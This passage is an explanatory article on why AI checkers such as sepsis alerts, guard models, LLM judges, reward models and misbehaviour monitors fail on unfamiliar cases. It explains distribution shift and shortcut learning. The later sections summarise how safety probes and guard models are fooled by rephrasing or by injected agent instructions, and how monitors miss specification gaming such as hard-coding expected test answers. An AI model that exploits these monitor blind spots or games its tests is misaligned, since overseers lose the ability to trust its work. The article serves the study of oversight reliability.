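# Why AI-assisted checks that pass routine cases can fail on unfamiliar ones

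## What is AI-assisted review, and what makes a case unfamiliar to it?

Organisations check material such as medical scans, social media posts, exam answers and chatbot replies before acting on it or letting it through. AI systems now do a growing share of this checking. An *AI checker* is any AI system that judges, scores or flags material, whether or not a person sees the result. In *AI-assisted review*, a person makes the decision, either with an AI checker's advice or only on the cases the checker refers to them.

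Before relying on a check, an organisation normally validates it by running it on past cases whose correct answers it knows and counting the mistakes. That count is a fair guide to future cases of the same kind. How useful it is for a new kind of case depends on who looks at the case and what is new about it.

### Four ways to share the work

AI-assisted review involves up to three parties. The first produces the work, and could be a student, a person who posts a video, or another AI system. An AI checker examines the work, and a human reviewer may examine it too. The arrangements below differ mainly in how much of the work the human reviewer sees.

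Sometimes the AI judges alone, as an email spam filter does. An *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades the outputs of other models, can also work this way. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual forms. The judge may score one answer at a time or compare several, and it may work alone, in a "jury" of models, or with a person involved. When a company picks the better of two chatbots from a single judge's scores on thousands of answers, its employees may not have read any of those answers.

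More often the AI advises a person. For example, a radiologist reads every scan alongside a computer-vision system's output and can overrule the system on any of them. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls this by far the most popular way to combine humans and AI.

The AI can also filter what a person sees. On social platforms, a model usually catches the posts that plainly break the rules, and human moderators get the ambiguous ones, where common sense and a feel for the local culture help. But moderators can only judge the posts that reach them. If the model confidently passes a new kind of harmful post, no moderator reviews it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that oversight in general depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, and that hiring competent reviewers does not control which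 ones do.

Finally, a person can audit the AI on a sample. The Texas Education Agency uses an automated engine to score pupils' written answers in the state tests, then sends at least 25 percent of the answers to human scorers, whose scores are used to monitor the engine. According to the agency's 2024 study of the scheme, these answers include a random sample and ones on which the engine had low confidence. Like other real arrangements, this one mixes types of review, since sending people the low-confidence answers is filtering. Only the random sample can turn up answers that the engine scored confidently but wrongly.

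People often use "human in the loop" for any system that involves a person, which obscures how much the person's role can vary. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use ideas from the theory of computation to distinguish three degrees of involvement. In the first, a person only monitors a system that would produce its answer anyway. In the second, the system does its work and then hands over to a person for one final action. In the third, the person and the system interact closely, and the system can consult the person repeatedly as it works. They argue that both the safety and the legal status of these arrangements vary greatly.

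### How the mix of cases can change

A *distribution*, in plain words, is the mix of cases that a check receives: which kinds turn up, and how often. Take a hospital alert that scans patients' records for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Let x stand for what the alert receives about a patient (age, temperature, heart rate, laboratory results) and y for the right answer, sepsis or no sepsis. Then P(x) is how common each set of readings is, P(y) is how common sepsis is, and P(y|x) is the chance of sepsis given the readings. The full mix of patients and right answers, P(x,y), splits up in two equivalent ways:

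P(x,y) = P(y|x) · P(x) = P(x|y) · P(y)

The new term, P(x|y), describes what the readings look like among patients who have sepsis, or among those who do not.

Validation assumes that future patients come from the same distribution, P(x,y), as past patients. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the cases an organisation used to build or test a check and the cases it now receives. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sorts shifts by which part of the formula changes and which stays the same. Below, P describes the validation data and P′ describes the patients now in the hospital.

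In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but their relation to the right answer does not, so P′(x) ≠ P(x) while P′(y|x) = P(y|x). Suppose the hospital takes over some rural clinics and its patients are now older. An 85-year-old with given readings is as likely to have sepsis as an identical patient was last year, but the hospital now sees more 85-year-olds. If the training data included only a few of them, the alert's estimates for that age group may have been poor all along, which hardly mattered while such patients were rare.

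In *label shift*, also called prior probability shift or prevalence shift, the share of bad cases changes (P′(y) ≠ P(y)), but cases within each class look the same as before (P′(x|y) = P(x|y)). Suppose that in a hard winter the share of patients with sepsis rises from 5% to 10%, and septic patients look the way they always did. The chance of sepsis given a patient's readings then rises too. Take a set of readings nine times as common among septic patients as among the rest. By Bayes' rule, those readings mean a 32% chance of sepsis when 5% of patients have it, and a 50% chance when 10% do. An alert that still reports 32% is now too low.

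In *concept shift*, the relation between the readings and the correct answer changes, so P′(y|x) ≠ P(y|x), for some reason other than a change in how common the bad cases are. A hospital can cause this by adopting a new definition of sepsis, so that some patients who counted as septic last month no longer do. Outside events can also cause it. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off its sepsis alert in April 2020 because of spurious alarms. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and the chance of bacterial sepsis. They also attribute the alarms to changes in the patient population, which means P(x) had changed too, and real shifts usually combine more than one kind in this way.

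### Unfamiliar cases, and what they are not

A distribution shift affects a whole stream of cases. A single case is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if the data that the check's makers used to build and validate it contain no cases of that kind, or almost none. An *in-distribution* case comes from the same mix as those data. A shift like the hard winter above can happen without a single OOD patient, and a patient with a disease that no doctor has yet described is an OOD case even if the stream has otherwise stayed the same.

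Even specialists use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) to mean different things. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four meanings and warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. For checking, it matters a good deal whether an unfamiliar input still has a right answer among the available labels. If a classifier is trained on photographs of cats and dogs, a cartoon cat still has a correct label, but an aeroplane does not. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, treat the first case as covariate shift and the second as semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class that the classifier has no label for.

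Whether a case is unfamiliar also depends on which training data it is missing from. Large language models learn from so much text in their first round of training that hardly anything is wholly new to them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that *guard models*, which are trained to label conversations with an AI system as safe or unsafe, learn what counts as safe mostly in later rounds, from labelled examples. A type of misbehaviour missing from those examples can then count as unfamiliar, even if the earlier text describes it many times. Absence from the labelled examples seems the right criterion for a checker, since its job is labelling.

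A rare case need not be unfamiliar. Li and colleagues point out that an outlier may come from a thinly populated part of the same distribution. A hospital may admit a centenarian with sepsis only once a year, but a training set that covers many hospitals over ten years will still include many such patients. Unfamiliar cases can also become common. In the spring of 2020, for example, patients with COVID-19, a new disease, arrived at hospitals every day.

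Difficulty is also separate from unfamiliarity. A patient with a slight fever and borderline laboratory results is hard to judge, but every hospital has seen thousands of such patients. The checker should have low confidence on these cases even though they are familiar. It can also have high confidence on an unfamiliar case. The cat-and-dog classifier may confidently label the aeroplane "dog" because the aeroplane happens to share the features it uses to tell dogs from cats. A checker's confidence is therefore an unreliable sign of whether a case is familiar.

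Deliberate deception overlaps with unfamiliarity more than rarity or difficulty does, since anyone trying to get something past a check has good reason to look for material it handles badly. *Jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make an AI system break its own rules, are the standard example. But an old jailbreak that is in every training set is deceptive and familiar, and plenty of unfamiliar material is innocent. Feng and colleagues give the example of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which are far from the training data. *OOD detectors*, methods that score how unlike the reference data a case is without judging whether it is good or bad, could flag these conversations. Such a score can be used to withhold a verdict. The sepsis alert of Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, marks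 unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" and makes no prediction for them.

### New to the machine, new to the person

So far, whether a case counts as unfamiliar has depended on the checker's data. The human reviewer has different experience and often different information. In Nalisnick and colleagues' notation, the model receives x, while the person may also know further facts, z, that nobody enters into the system. For example, a doctor who has treated a patient for years may know that a racing heart is normal for that patient.

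A case can be new to the AI, to the person, or to both. A doctor who trained in the tropics recognises malaria at once, but an AI alert's training data, if they come from a cold country, contain almost no cases of it. A junior doctor may see an odd form of sepsis for the first time when the AI's training set has three hundred examples. The first COVID-19 patients were new to both doctors and AI.

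When only one party lacks the relevant knowledge, the other can in principle correct the error, but whether that happens depends on how the two work together. If the AI judges alone, the doctor's knowledge of malaria cannot help. If it filters cases, the doctor can help only with the patients it refers to her, and a filter that receives only x cannot tell which cases her knowledge of z would settle. If it advises, she sees every patient but may still show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice over contrary evidence.

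### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the hospital validates its sepsis alert on 1,000 past patients, 50 of whom had sepsis. For this check, a "bad" case is a patient with sepsis, and a "good" case is one without.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of bad cases that the check flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of good cases that it wrongly flags (95 of 950, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are bad (40 of 135, or about 30%). Precision is the figure the nurses notice, since they answer 135 alarms and find sepsis in 40 cases.

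The alert scores each patient and fires when the score passes a threshold that the hospital chooses. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but raises more false alarms, so recall means little without the false positive rate. Feng and colleagues therefore set their threshold so that it flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations before comparing recall.

These figures do not all survive a shift equally well. González and colleagues give the formula for the share of cases flagged, where p is the share of bad cases:

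share flagged = recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

In the table this is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.135, which matches the 135 alarms. In the hard winter p becomes 0.10. Septic patients look the same as before, so recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%, but the alert now flags 170 patients in 1,000 and is right about 80 of them. Precision rises from 30% to 47% even though the alert hasn't changed. If sepsis fell to 1% of patients, precision would drop below 8%. Under covariate shift or concept shift, recall can change too. If the older patients from the rural clinics run less of a fever when they have sepsis, the alert will miss more of them.

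*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, the verdicts it gives at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose the alert reports a 30% chance of sepsis for every patient it flags and a 1% chance for everyone else. It is well calibrated on the table's patients, since 40 of the 135 flagged patients had sepsis, as did 10 of the other 865. In the hard winter it still reports 30% for the flagged patients, but 47% of them have sepsis. As González and colleagues note, calibration holds only for a given sample of cases. An alert can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. If it gave all 1,000 patients in the table a 5% chance of sepsis, it would match the overall rate but wouldn't distinguish the patients who had sepsis from those who didn't.

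## Why can a check score well overall and still fail on unfamiliar cases?

An overall accuracy figure is an average over all the cases in a test, and nearly all of them are usually routine. If p is the share of unfamiliar cases, then

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × routine accuracy + p × unfamiliar accuracy

Suppose a checker is right on 98% of routine cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones, which is worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. If only 1% of cases are unfamiliar, its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 40%, or 97.4%. In a test of 1,000 cases, nobody could reliably tell 97.4% from 98%. Even if the checker got every unfamiliar case wrong, it would still score 97.0%.

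If p rises to 20%, as it might in a hospital when a new disease arrives, overall accuracy drops to 86.4%, even though the checker is as good at each kind of case as before. A second checker that is right 97.4% of the time on both kinds of case would have matched the first one's score in the original test, but it would still score 97.4% after the rise in p.

Accuracy on unfamiliar cases tends to be low partly because training also relies on an average. It usually adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the training examples. Mistakes on a kind of case that makes up 0.1% of those examples hardly affect the average, and mistakes on a missing kind don't affect it at all. In *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, Bayram and Ahmed (2023) trained standard classifiers on 20,000 artificial data points clustered around one centre. They then moved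 or stretched the distribution of test points without changing the rule that determines the right answers. The classifiers were strongly biased towards regions where training points were dense. The effect on accuracy depended on the task. With two input variables, the most robust method lost at most about 2% of its accuracy, but with four variables most of the losses exceeded 25%.

### What a clean test rules out

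Making a random test or audit bigger adds few unfamiliar cases when such cases are rare. If they are 0.1% of the stream, the chance that a random test of 500 cases contains none is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The score then doesn't measure accuracy on unfamiliar cases at all. A test needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including even one, and one is too few to estimate accuracy. To measure accuracy on unfamiliar cases to within ten percentage points, an organisation needs roughly 100 of them, so it would have to find the right answers for about 100,000 random cases.

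Statisticians use the *rule of three* for tests in which nothing goes wrong: if a check makes no mistakes in n cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To see why, call the true failure rate f. The chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − f)^n. The largest failure rate that would still give a clean test 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

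Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. After 500 cases without a failure, the limit is 0.6%.

This limit applies to the distribution that supplied the 500 cases. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution. Even within that distribution, the limit applies only to the average failure rate. If unfamiliar cases are 0.1% of the stream, a check that fails on all of them but never on routine cases has an overall failure rate of 0.1%, well below 0.6%. To get the 0.6% limit for unfamiliar cases, the organisation would have to test 500 unfamiliar cases without a failure. The cases must also be independent, so 500 scans from 20 patients provide much less evidence than 500 scans from 500 patients.

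### How far the error can rise

An organisation that expects its cases to change might hope to work out a ceiling on the new error from the old one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved such a bound. Let S be the old distribution (the "source") and T the new one (the "target"). For any classifier h from a class H of possible classifiers,

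ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the classifier's error rate on the new cases, and ε_S(h), which ordinary validation estimates, is its error rate on the old ones.

The *divergence* d(S, T) measures how differently the old and new cases look to classifiers of this type. Take two classifiers from H and compare how often they disagree with each other on old cases and on new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces. If it is large, two classifiers that gave almost the same answers in validation may give very different answers on the new cases. Nobody needs the right answers to count disagreements, so unlabelled cases are enough to estimate this term. With m unlabelled cases from each distribution, Ben-David and colleagues add a sampling margin of

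4 √[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

where V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of classifiers is, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The margin shrinks as m grows.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H can achieve on the two distributions:

λ = min over h′ in H of [ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′)]

Because λ includes an error rate on the new cases, nobody can measure it without labels for those cases. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the most relevant case. A small λ is plausible in one of their examples, moving a spam filter to a new user, because people mostly agree about what spam is.

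Assuming that λ, the lowest combined error a single alert can have on old and new cases, is small is much riskier for cases of a new kind. Suppose a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis that changes the right answer for 10% of its patients, but the mix of patients stays the same. The divergence is zero because the old and new records look alike. But no alert can match both definitions, so λ is at least 10%, and nobody could detect this from the new records alone.

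### Why unlabelled cases are not enough

A hospital has its new patients' records immediately, but the right answers are expensive and often come late. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, asked when such records are enough to work out a classifier's accuracy on the new cases. They assumed perfect knowledge of the old distribution, including the right answers, and of how common each input is in the new one. They proved that even this is not enough without an assumption about the shift that determines P′(y|x), the chance of each answer given the input in the new distribution. Without such an assumption, the same records could have different sets of right answers, and the classifier's accuracy would depend on which set was true.

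The sepsis alert from the previous section used to flag 135 patients in 1,000 and now flags 170. Suppose, for simplicity, that we know nothing about a patient except whether the alert flagged them. The rise could come from a label shift, as in the hard winter, or from a covariate shift that brings in more patients whose readings trigger the alert.

| | Alarms per 1,000 patients | Flagged patients with sepsis | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
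|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At validation | 135 | 40 | 30% | 80% | 89.5% |
| Now, if label shift | 170 | 80 | 47% | 80% | 89.0% |
| Now, if covariate shift | 170 | about 50 | 30% | 84% | 87.1% |

The unlabelled data are identical in the last two rows, so any method that gets one row right must get the other wrong. Garg and colleagues make this point with a similar example. If the definition of sepsis may also have changed, the 170 alarms are compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100%. Tests that monitor a data stream for shift can detect the rise in alarms, but they cannot determine which row describes the hospital.

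Assuming the right type of shift helps less when cases are truly new. Under covariate shift, an analyst can reweight the validation cases by P′(x)/P(x). If 85-year-olds are now four times as common, each past mistake on an 85-year-old counts four times. But if a kind of patient never appeared before, P(x) is zero and there are no past mistakes to reweight. Garg and colleagues' version of the covariate shift assumption therefore requires that every new input could already have occurred under the old distribution.

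In practice, estimates from unlabelled data can still be good. Garg and colleagues' method sets a threshold for the classifier's confidence so that the share of validation cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the estimate of accuracy on the new cases. For classifiers of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the estimates were off by about one percentage point on average under natural shifts, such as a freshly collected set of photographs. When the new images showed subtypes of objects that were absent from training, the average error was 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset, and the rival methods were all off by more than 20. The method depends on confidence relating to correctness roughly as it did on the validation cases, which is most doubtful for unfamiliar cases.

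### Equal scores, different behaviour

Checkers that score almost the same in validation can also perform very differently on unfamiliar cases. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as a model's starting values. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The ordinary scores did not reliably predict which models would do best on the pixelated images.

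D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The data largely determine how a model should treat familiar cases, but chance details of training determine how it treats others. This is a separate problem from a misleading cue in the data. Some skin-cancer images, for example, contain ink marks that doctors drew around suspicious lesions. Using the ink helps a model score well on such images, so repeated training runs would probably share that defect, whereas underspecification makes the runs differ in how they treat unfamiliar cases.

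D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained ten versions of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the seed. The versions' accuracy differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The new-camera test was much smaller (287 images against 3,712), which alone would increase the spread, but a statistical test indicated that sample size was unlikely to explain the difference. Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

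When a supplier updates a checker, the new version may treat unfamiliar cases differently, even if it was retrained on the same data and gets the same validation score. Evidence about how the old version handled those cases may therefore no longer apply.

### When routine and shifted accuracy rise together

A routine score is still some guide to accuracy on shifted cases. Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, on both ordinary and shifted test sets. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, on axes that stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in shifted accuracy for ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of that benchmark, and 98.4% in a satellite-image task where the training images dated from 2002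 to 2013 and the shifted test images from 2016 to 2018. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same distribution, moved it along the line.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, controls for in-domain performance before comparing results across test sets that differ from the training data.

This is compatible with underspecification. Miller and colleagues' models ranged from poor to excellent, and across a range that wide, models that do better on one test tend to do better on the other. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 models had almost the same routine score, so routine skill could explain very little of their differences under shift.

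But the line doesn't always appear. One exception Miller and colleagues report is Camelyon17, a task in which models look for tumours in images of breast cancer tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. The researchers' theoretical explanation of the line also assumes that the direction of the shift doesn't depend on the models. The relation can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, as a spammer does by rewriting messages until one gets past the filter.

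Sometimes checks that score better on familiar cases score worse on unfamiliar ones. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks trained on the same tissue images and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within most of the networks, the versions that did better on images from the familiar hospitals did worse on images from the new one. This can happen when a feature predicts the answer in the familiar data but misleads in the new data, so that relying on it more raises one score and lowers the other. Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of the five other datasets they tried.

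They argue that earlier studies missed the reversal because of the models they compared. In their own experiments, the reversal disappeared when they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. An organisation that always selects the model with the best routine score could miss the reversal in the same way, and would discard the models that handle the shift best.

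Errors in the training labels can also cause a reversal. For *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region gave a misleading clue to the label. With clean labels, routine and shifted accuracy rose together. When the researchers added extreme label noise, with a probability of 0.5, and trained the models until they fitted every wrong label, the relation became negative. When training stopped earlier, the relation was weaker but still positive. In a simpler simulation, more data with noisy labels raised routine accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy. In another experiment, on coloured digits, the positive relation survived low levels of noise. Still, the labels used to train a checker often come from human reviewers, who make mistakes.

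An average over all the shifted cases can also hide a large subset on which models with higher routine accuracy tend to do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data. Across all of these X-rays, the correlation between the models' routine and shifted accuracy was 0.86. But when the researchers searched for the images on which the relation was most negative, they found a subset of 55,000, about 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. In a dataset of toxic and harmless comments, the relation was negative on about half of the shifted cases.

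The reversal remained when Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that had played no part in choosing the images, even models with a different type of architecture. This makes it less likely that their search, which was designed to find reversals, found a fluke. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal. The size of the reversed subset varied a lot, and it was only 6% of the images in a dataset that tests whether models can recognise objects in sketches. Vision-language models that had no explicit training on these datasets mostly showed strong positive correlations even on the selected images. Salaudeen and colleagues don't count this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been new to those models, or both may have been in their training data.

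The choice of benchmarks may also make the line look more general than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks show the pattern because they leave out the harmful changes in misleading cues that they are supposed to test. Specialised training can also make a model worse on unfamiliar cases. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a language model tuned for one distribution beat its untuned version there, but the advantage shrank as the test material became less similar, and on distant material the tuned model did worse. Many AI checkers are general models tuned on one organisation's labelled cases, so they could plausibly have the same problem.

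Without other information, choosing the checker with the higher routine score is still a sensible default, at least for mild shifts and when nobody is trying to get past the check. But that score does not show how accurate the checker will be on shifted cases. Even where the relationship between routine and shifted accuracy across checkers is nearly perfectly linear, shifted accuracy can be well below routine accuracy. Measuring the gap requires labelled examples of the shift, which exist only for shifts that somebody has already met or thought to simulate.

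## How do AI checkers go wrong on material unlike what they were tested on?

AI checkers tend to fail on unfamiliar material because they may have learned a surface feature that happened to go with the right answer in their training data. They also give verdicts on kinds of material they have no examples of, often with high confidence. And when a person or another AI system keeps trying until a checker gives a certain verdict, the result is more likely than usual to be something the checker misjudges.

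### Surface features that stand in for the answer

Suppose a company trains a checker on harmful requests from one collection and harmless requests from another. Most of the harmful ones happen to begin "How to make", and few of the harmless ones do. Training favours any feature that separates the two groups, and the opening words separate them about as well as the meaning does. The opening words also work on held-out requests from the same collections, so validation can't show whether the checker relies on them or on the meaning. The difference becomes clear only when someone phrases a harmful request differently or makes a harmless one with the same opening, such as "How to make soup".

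Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a paper on AI judges of speech, describes it as an easily observed property influencing a judgment more than the quality the judge is supposed to assess does. For written answers, the property may be length or the order in which the judge sees the answers. Speech has others, such as loudness, pitch and speaking rate.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether *probes* rely on shortcuts. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests with over 98% accuracy on requests held out from the collections they were trained on. On two other collections of harmful requests, they recognised between 0% and 43%, depending on the language model and the training data.

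To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their phrasing. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o then rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy on the two collections tested rose to between 83% and 100%. Alarming words also led to false positives, with the probes flagging 40% to 80% of innocent questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

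Wang and colleagues also found that a much simpler classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored 84% to 100% on the original collections. Surface features are therefore enough to do well on those collections, but this result doesn't show that the probes relied on them. The rewriting experiment is better evidence that they did, because it changed the meaning and kept the phrasing.

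*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares 70 harmful requests with 70 legitimate ones about the same material. It reports that some probes that ranked examples well in broad test sets did substantially worse on these matched requests. Resetting the threshold did not remove the errors.

An AI judge can give the wrong verdict even when its activations contain information that points to the right one. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, gave 50 LLM judges pairs of answers in which the better-looking answer was the worse one. The judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance, although their median score on easier pairs was 89%. A probe trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a control with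 shuffled labels.

But this probe was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, where choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%. An organisation facing a new kind of case has no such labels. Wang and colleagues' probes are closer to that situation because they were tested on collections they had not been trained on.

Removing a known shortcut can also cause new problems. Developers train chatbots with the help of *reward models*, which score answers by how well people would like them. Many of these models are biased toward long answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models typically rely on several correlated surface features, and correcting one can cause training to reinforce the others instead. The paper cites Bu and colleagues, who tested two ways of weakening the link between length and score. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the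 failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

Reward models can do well on material that looks nothing like their training data. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts to test reward models. A model tuned on Python programming questions picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, but it did much worse on tests that separated following instructions from things that usually accompany it. For example, models tuned on ordinary instructions often preferred a disobedient answer if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Clymer and colleagues then selected 15 diverse shifts that standard tuning handled badly. On six of these, even the best method they tried scored close to chance or below it.

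Larger models did better on shifts that were merely extreme, but on average no better on those designed to expose a particular mistake. These were 2023 models, and newer ones may well avoid the specific mistakes, but the result suggests that you can't reliably predict how badly a checker will handle a case from how strange it looks. A checker can do worse on a routine-looking request than on one from a distant subject if the shortcut it relies on no longer leads to the right answer.

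### Verdicts where there were no examples

A classifier assigns a verdict to every possible input, including kinds that its training data lack. Take a sepsis alert that uses only heart rate and has learned from adult patients:

chance of sepsis = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (heart rate − 120)))

The alert reports a 2% chance of sepsis at 80 beats a minute, 50% at 120, and 95% at 150. Suppose these figures are about right for adults. A healthy newborn's heart can also beat 150 times a minute, and because the formula ignores weight, the alert would report a 95% chance of sepsis for a three-kilogram baby too. The formula also doesn't account for how many similar patients were in the training data, so its predictions become more confident as heart rate rises above 120, however unfamiliar the patient is.

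A neural network's confidence doesn't always rise with distance from its training data. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model that compares summaries. When they translated the texts and summaries from English into French, Spanish and German, its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 64.4% on average. The typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 14.5 to 19.8 percentage points. Translating only the summaries did more damage than translating only the source texts.

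The researchers also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the summaries. With light scrambling, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence dropped too, and calibration was better than on normal text. In this model at least, overconfidence was worst just outside the familiar range. The researchers note that the original preference between two summaries may no longer hold once both are mostly nonsense, so the results for heavy scrambling are harder to interpret.

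Like D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, reward models with similar scores on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared separately trained reward models with ones derived from a chatbot that had been trained on human preferences. The two kinds were roughly tied on familiar data, with the separate models winning 52% of the comparisons. The separate models won more than 90% on unfamiliar data, where the derived models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower.

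More recent tests show larger drops, but novelty is not the only thing that changes in them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly user prompts that had not been released before. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. But on most of the new test a model must choose among four answers instead of two, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%, and Malik and colleagues also tried to make the questions harder. We can't tell how much of the drop came from unfamiliarity.

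Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 answers. The scores were a worse guide to which reward model would train a good chatbot. Among reward models that suited the chatbot, scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. Even with a strong benchmark score, results dropped significantly when the reward model was built on a different model from the chatbot or trained on different prompts.

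*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guard models' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks with their accuracy on 145 newly written ones. One model, Qwen3Guard-8B, was 57.2 points less accurate on the new prompts. The public prompts may have been in its training data, but the new ones were also subtler, and either could have contributed to the gap.

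*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model that Meta released for general use, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the hostile instructions in AgentDojo, a test for AI agents that use tools. It wrongly blocked similar shares of the good cases, 9% and 10% respectively, which makes the detection rates easier to compare. Meta designed the model to recognise harmful content, and an instruction that misdirects an agent need not contain any.

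### Training on the wrong kinds of misbehaviour

Training a checker on many kinds of misbehaviour might help it catch a new kind. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on language models that look for misbehaviour in other models' work. Feng and colleagues' MOOD benchmark also deals with misbehaviour absent from training.

AutoMonitor-Bench pairs each of its 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a good response to a similar task. The misbehaviour falls into three categories. Safety and permission violations include insecure code and help with harmful requests. Sycophancy and bias covers cases in which a hint in the prompt makes a model abandon a correct answer. In *specification gaming*, a model exploits a loophole in how a task is set or graded instead of doing what the task is meant to achieve, for example by hard-coding the answers that a test expects. The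 *miss rate* is the share of misbehaviour that the checker fails to flag (one minus recall), and the *false alarm rate* is the share of good responses that it wrongly flags (the false positive rate).

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on up to 153,581 examples. Their training sets covered safety violations and sycophancy but not specification gaming. Training on insecure code alone cut the miss rate on new examples of insecure code from 0.59 to 0.00, with a false alarm rate of 0.03. On specification gaming in code, the base model had a miss rate of 0.49, which rose to 0.86 after training on insecure code alone and to 0.70 after training on the full set.

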